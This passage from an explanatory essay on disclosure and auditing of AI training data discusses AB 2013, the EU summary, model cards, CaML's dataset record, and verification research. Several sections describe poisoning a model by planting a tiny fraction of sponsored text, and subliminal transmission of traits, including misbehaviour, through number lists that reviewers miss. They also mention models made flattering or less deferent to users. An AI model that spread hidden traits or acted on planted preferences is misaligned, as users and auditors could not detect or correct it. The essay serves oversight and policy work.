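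Before enforcement began, hardly any providers published the required summaries of their training content. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found five summaries published by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many had released updated models by then. The threat of fines may have changed this since.

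### What developers publish voluntarily

Researchers had proposed standard documents for datasets and models long before either law. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a paper by Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, suggested that every dataset should come with answers to a list of questions, including who created it and why, and who funded it. This voluntary form addresses hidden sponsors better than either law does.

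On Hugging Face, the equivalent documents are dataset cards and model cards. A card is a page of free text with fields for details such as the licence, the parent model and the training datasets. If the uploader names the parent, the site can link the two models, so users can trace a model's ancestry. But uploaders can leave any of this blank. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of Hugging Face which found that only 44.2 per cent of models had a card, and that the cards varied greatly in structure and content.

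Some hobbyists are more candid than large companies. The model cards for conservative-gpt2 and Comrade-ai-2 declare a slant because the models were built to have one. But cards are voluntary, so people who want a slant to go unnoticed can leave it out, even though disclosure matters most for their models.

### A record for CaML's data

The table shows a short record filled in for the documents in CaML's main experiment. It also shows which items each law would require if it applied to CaML's retrained Llama, although the European law almost certainly doesn't apply.

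| Item | CaML's data | Required by AB 2013? | Required in the EU summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | CaML, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Yes, as the source or owner | Yes |
| Funder | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy (with Macroscopic Ventures) and unnamed private donors | No | No |
| Intended value | Compassion for animals and other non-humans | Partly, under how the data furthers the system's purpose | No |
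| Training stage | Midtraining-style documents, given to a model that was already an assistant | No | Not separately |
| Amount | About 2,500 documents, or 5.12 million tokens | Yes, though a range is enough | Only a very broad range |
| Method of writing | Gemini filled in a template and invented the figures | Only whether the data is synthetic, if the definition fits | Only which model wrote the text |
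| Measured effect | 76.8% on CaML's own test, falling to 52.2% after 5,000 unrelated chat examples; less deference to users | No | No |

The laws require stronger disclosure of the maker and the amount of data than of the funder, the method and the effect. The first two are little help to a user in predicting how the model will behave. CaML has published most of these items anyway, but they are spread over a paper, a template and several web pages, and anyone who downloads a copy of a copy may never find them.

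Any such record should give the most space to the method. Critics can object to CaML's invented studies only because CaML released the template that produced them. A group that disclosed only "synthetic documents about animal welfare" might be doing the same thing, yet it would look more respectable. Voluntary disclosure mainly hurts the groups that disclose, which is a good reason to make disclosing at least the method compulsory.

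### What a record would cost

CaML could fill in the first six items in perhaps an hour, because its members know the answers. Measuring the effect would take much more work, because a reliable figure requires training the model several times. A hobbyist should be free to write "not tested", which is still useful information.

AB 2013 has no threshold for company size, so as written it puts Lezlee Firestone, with about 500 handwritten questions and answers, under the same duty as OpenAI. Firestone could describe that dataset in a paragraph. Legal uncertainty is the bigger burden. Unlike OpenAI, a hobbyist can't hire a lawyer to work out whether a change is material or whether the summary has to cover Mistral's data too, so the law's vagueness is hardest on the people with the least to disclose.

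Two European ideas would help: limiting the record to what the retrainer added, and asking less of small developers. But the EU's computing threshold is the wrong way to decide who is exempt, because shifting a model's values takes so little computing. The number of people who use the model would be a better guide. An accurate label could be enough for a derivative with 11 downloads a month, but one built into a school's homework helper would need a full record.

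A duty to name funders could also discourage people from working on unpopular causes. Wikipedia's rule for paid editors suggests a compromise, since it applies only to people who receive or expect payment. Under a similar rule, a volunteer could publish a model under a username and declare that nobody paid for it.

### When a form becomes a political test

If a law required developers to state which values their data promotes, officials could refuse to deal with anyone who named a value they disliked. American agencies can already ask vendors for the results of political bias tests under the government's purchasing memorandum, M-26-04. A developer who expected to be refused would write something bland, and readers would not learn which values its data promotes.

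American courts have been wary of forms like this. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required social media companies to report on how they handled hate speech, racism and misinformation. The judges objected that the companies had to address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" in categories chosen by the state. Sokhansanj and Arnold conclude that legislators should require companies to disclose facts, not to judge themselves on contested questions. By that reasoning, requiring a list of data sources is legally safer than requiring an assessment of bias.

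The same court recently issued a roughly similar mixed ruling on another California law. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let the state require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report other indirect emissions and the financial risks of climate change.

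Most of the record for CaML would count as fact, but the intended value might not. A law could avoid this problem by requiring CaML to publish the instructions it gave to whoever wrote the data, whether a person or a model, rather than asking it to classify its own ideology. CaML's template shows what it wanted more clearly than any official category could, and publishing it doesn't commit CaML to anyone else's description of its views.

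This doesn't remove the danger entirely, because an official who dislikes animal advocates can also read a template. But Judge Bernal's point about consumers applies here. People may reject a model for its politics, and they need the facts to do so. The abuse would be a government punishing developers for truthful disclosures, and a disclosure law could forbid that directly.

### Checking a summary against the data

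Both laws rely on developers to describe their own data honestly. The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether the provider used particular content. If the data is private, outsiders can do little more than test the model for memorised text, as DFRLab did with Russian propaganda, and that test misses much of the data a model learned from.

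*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, a 2023 paper by Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, proposes a stronger check. The developer gives a verifier the training data, the order in which the model was trained on it, and copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier can rerun short stretches of training to see whether one copy leads to the next, and test whether each copy performs unusually well on the data it was supposedly just trained on. This is meant to catch developers who leave data out of the record or add data they never used. It requires a cooperative developer and a verifier trusted with all the data and weights, so it suits a regulator better than a journalist.

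Published data is much easier to audit. The Allen Institute for AI released the training data for its OLMo 2 models, and Ceron and colleagues used it in the study that found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset. They also found the pretraining text considerably more political than the post-training text. Left- and right-leaning documents often covered the same topics but appealed to different values and authorities, so counting topics alone would not have revealed the slant.

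An audit like this can measure a broad lean in the data but is a poor way to find planted text. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, one planted token in every 100,000 was enough to shift small models' preferences between companies. If the planted documents were about as long as the rest, a random sample of 200,000 documents would contain about two of them. An auditor who read both would probably mistake them for posts by Citroen enthusiasts. Searching the whole dataset for a known sponsor's websites or phrases works better, but only if the auditor already knows whom to suspect.

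### Predicting what data will teach

A more ambitious check estimates how a dataset would change a model before anyone trains on it. In the 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues tried this for fine-tuning data and three traits: malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. They first had a model answer questions with and without a trait, and recorded its internal activity for each answer as a long list of numbers. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction, v, that represents the trait.

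They then compared each training answer y with the answer y′ that the model would have given to the same prompt x by itself. If h is the model's internal activity, the predicted shift is the average over the dataset of

[h(x, y) − h(x, y′)] · v

A large positive result means the data would pull the model towards the trait. In two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this result predicted fairly well how strongly the model showed the trait after fine-tuning. It also identified harmful examples that an AI judge had read and approved.

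A developer could use a test of this kind to look for side effects in a dataset offered by an advocacy group. But the test finds only the traits someone has thought to measure, so an auditor who wasn't looking for reduced deference in CaML's data would have missed it. A prediction for one training stage is also weak evidence about the finished model, because post-training can reverse an effect, as it did with Tice and colleagues' documents about harmful AI.

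### Why reading the data may not be enough

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in their 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning* that some data can pass on a trait that no reader could find in it. They instructed a model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and filtered out everything except the numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these lists and asked it for its favourite animal. It named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training.

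Numbers from a model that the researchers had trained to misbehave made the copy misbehave too, even after they removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Other AI models couldn't reliably detect the trait in the number lists.

The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different origins. A model's outputs carry slight traces of its weights, and those traces affect only a model with nearly the same weights. The numbers therefore seem to contain no hidden message about owls that any reader could decode. The researchers also proved a limited version of this. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any subject, can't move the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer.

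Open-weight models are exposed to this because so many people start from the same few models. If a developer fine-tunes Llama on answers written by someone else's modified Llama, the new model might pick up some of the other's values along with its arithmetic. The experiments tested simple preferences and general misbehaviour, and a view on immigration or farming might not transfer as easily. But a developer can't rule it out by reading the dataset and finding nothing wrong.

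Knowing where data came from is a better defence here than inspecting it. The EU's requirement to name the model that wrote synthetic data gives developers the information they need to avoid data from models related to their own, even though it seemed to reveal little in CaML's case. The requirement would be more useful if the provider also had to disclose whether anyone had retrained that model or given it special instructions.

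People can also test the model itself without examining its training data. A retrained open-weight model and its parent are both public, so anyone can give them the same decisions and compare the results without the retrainer's permission. The tester still has to guess where the two models differ, as the ship-dispatch experiment showed. A base model has no parent, but its developer can release a copy from before post-training. Alibaba had published both versions of Qwen, which is the only reason Bladon and Bent could trace the model's preference for China to post-training.
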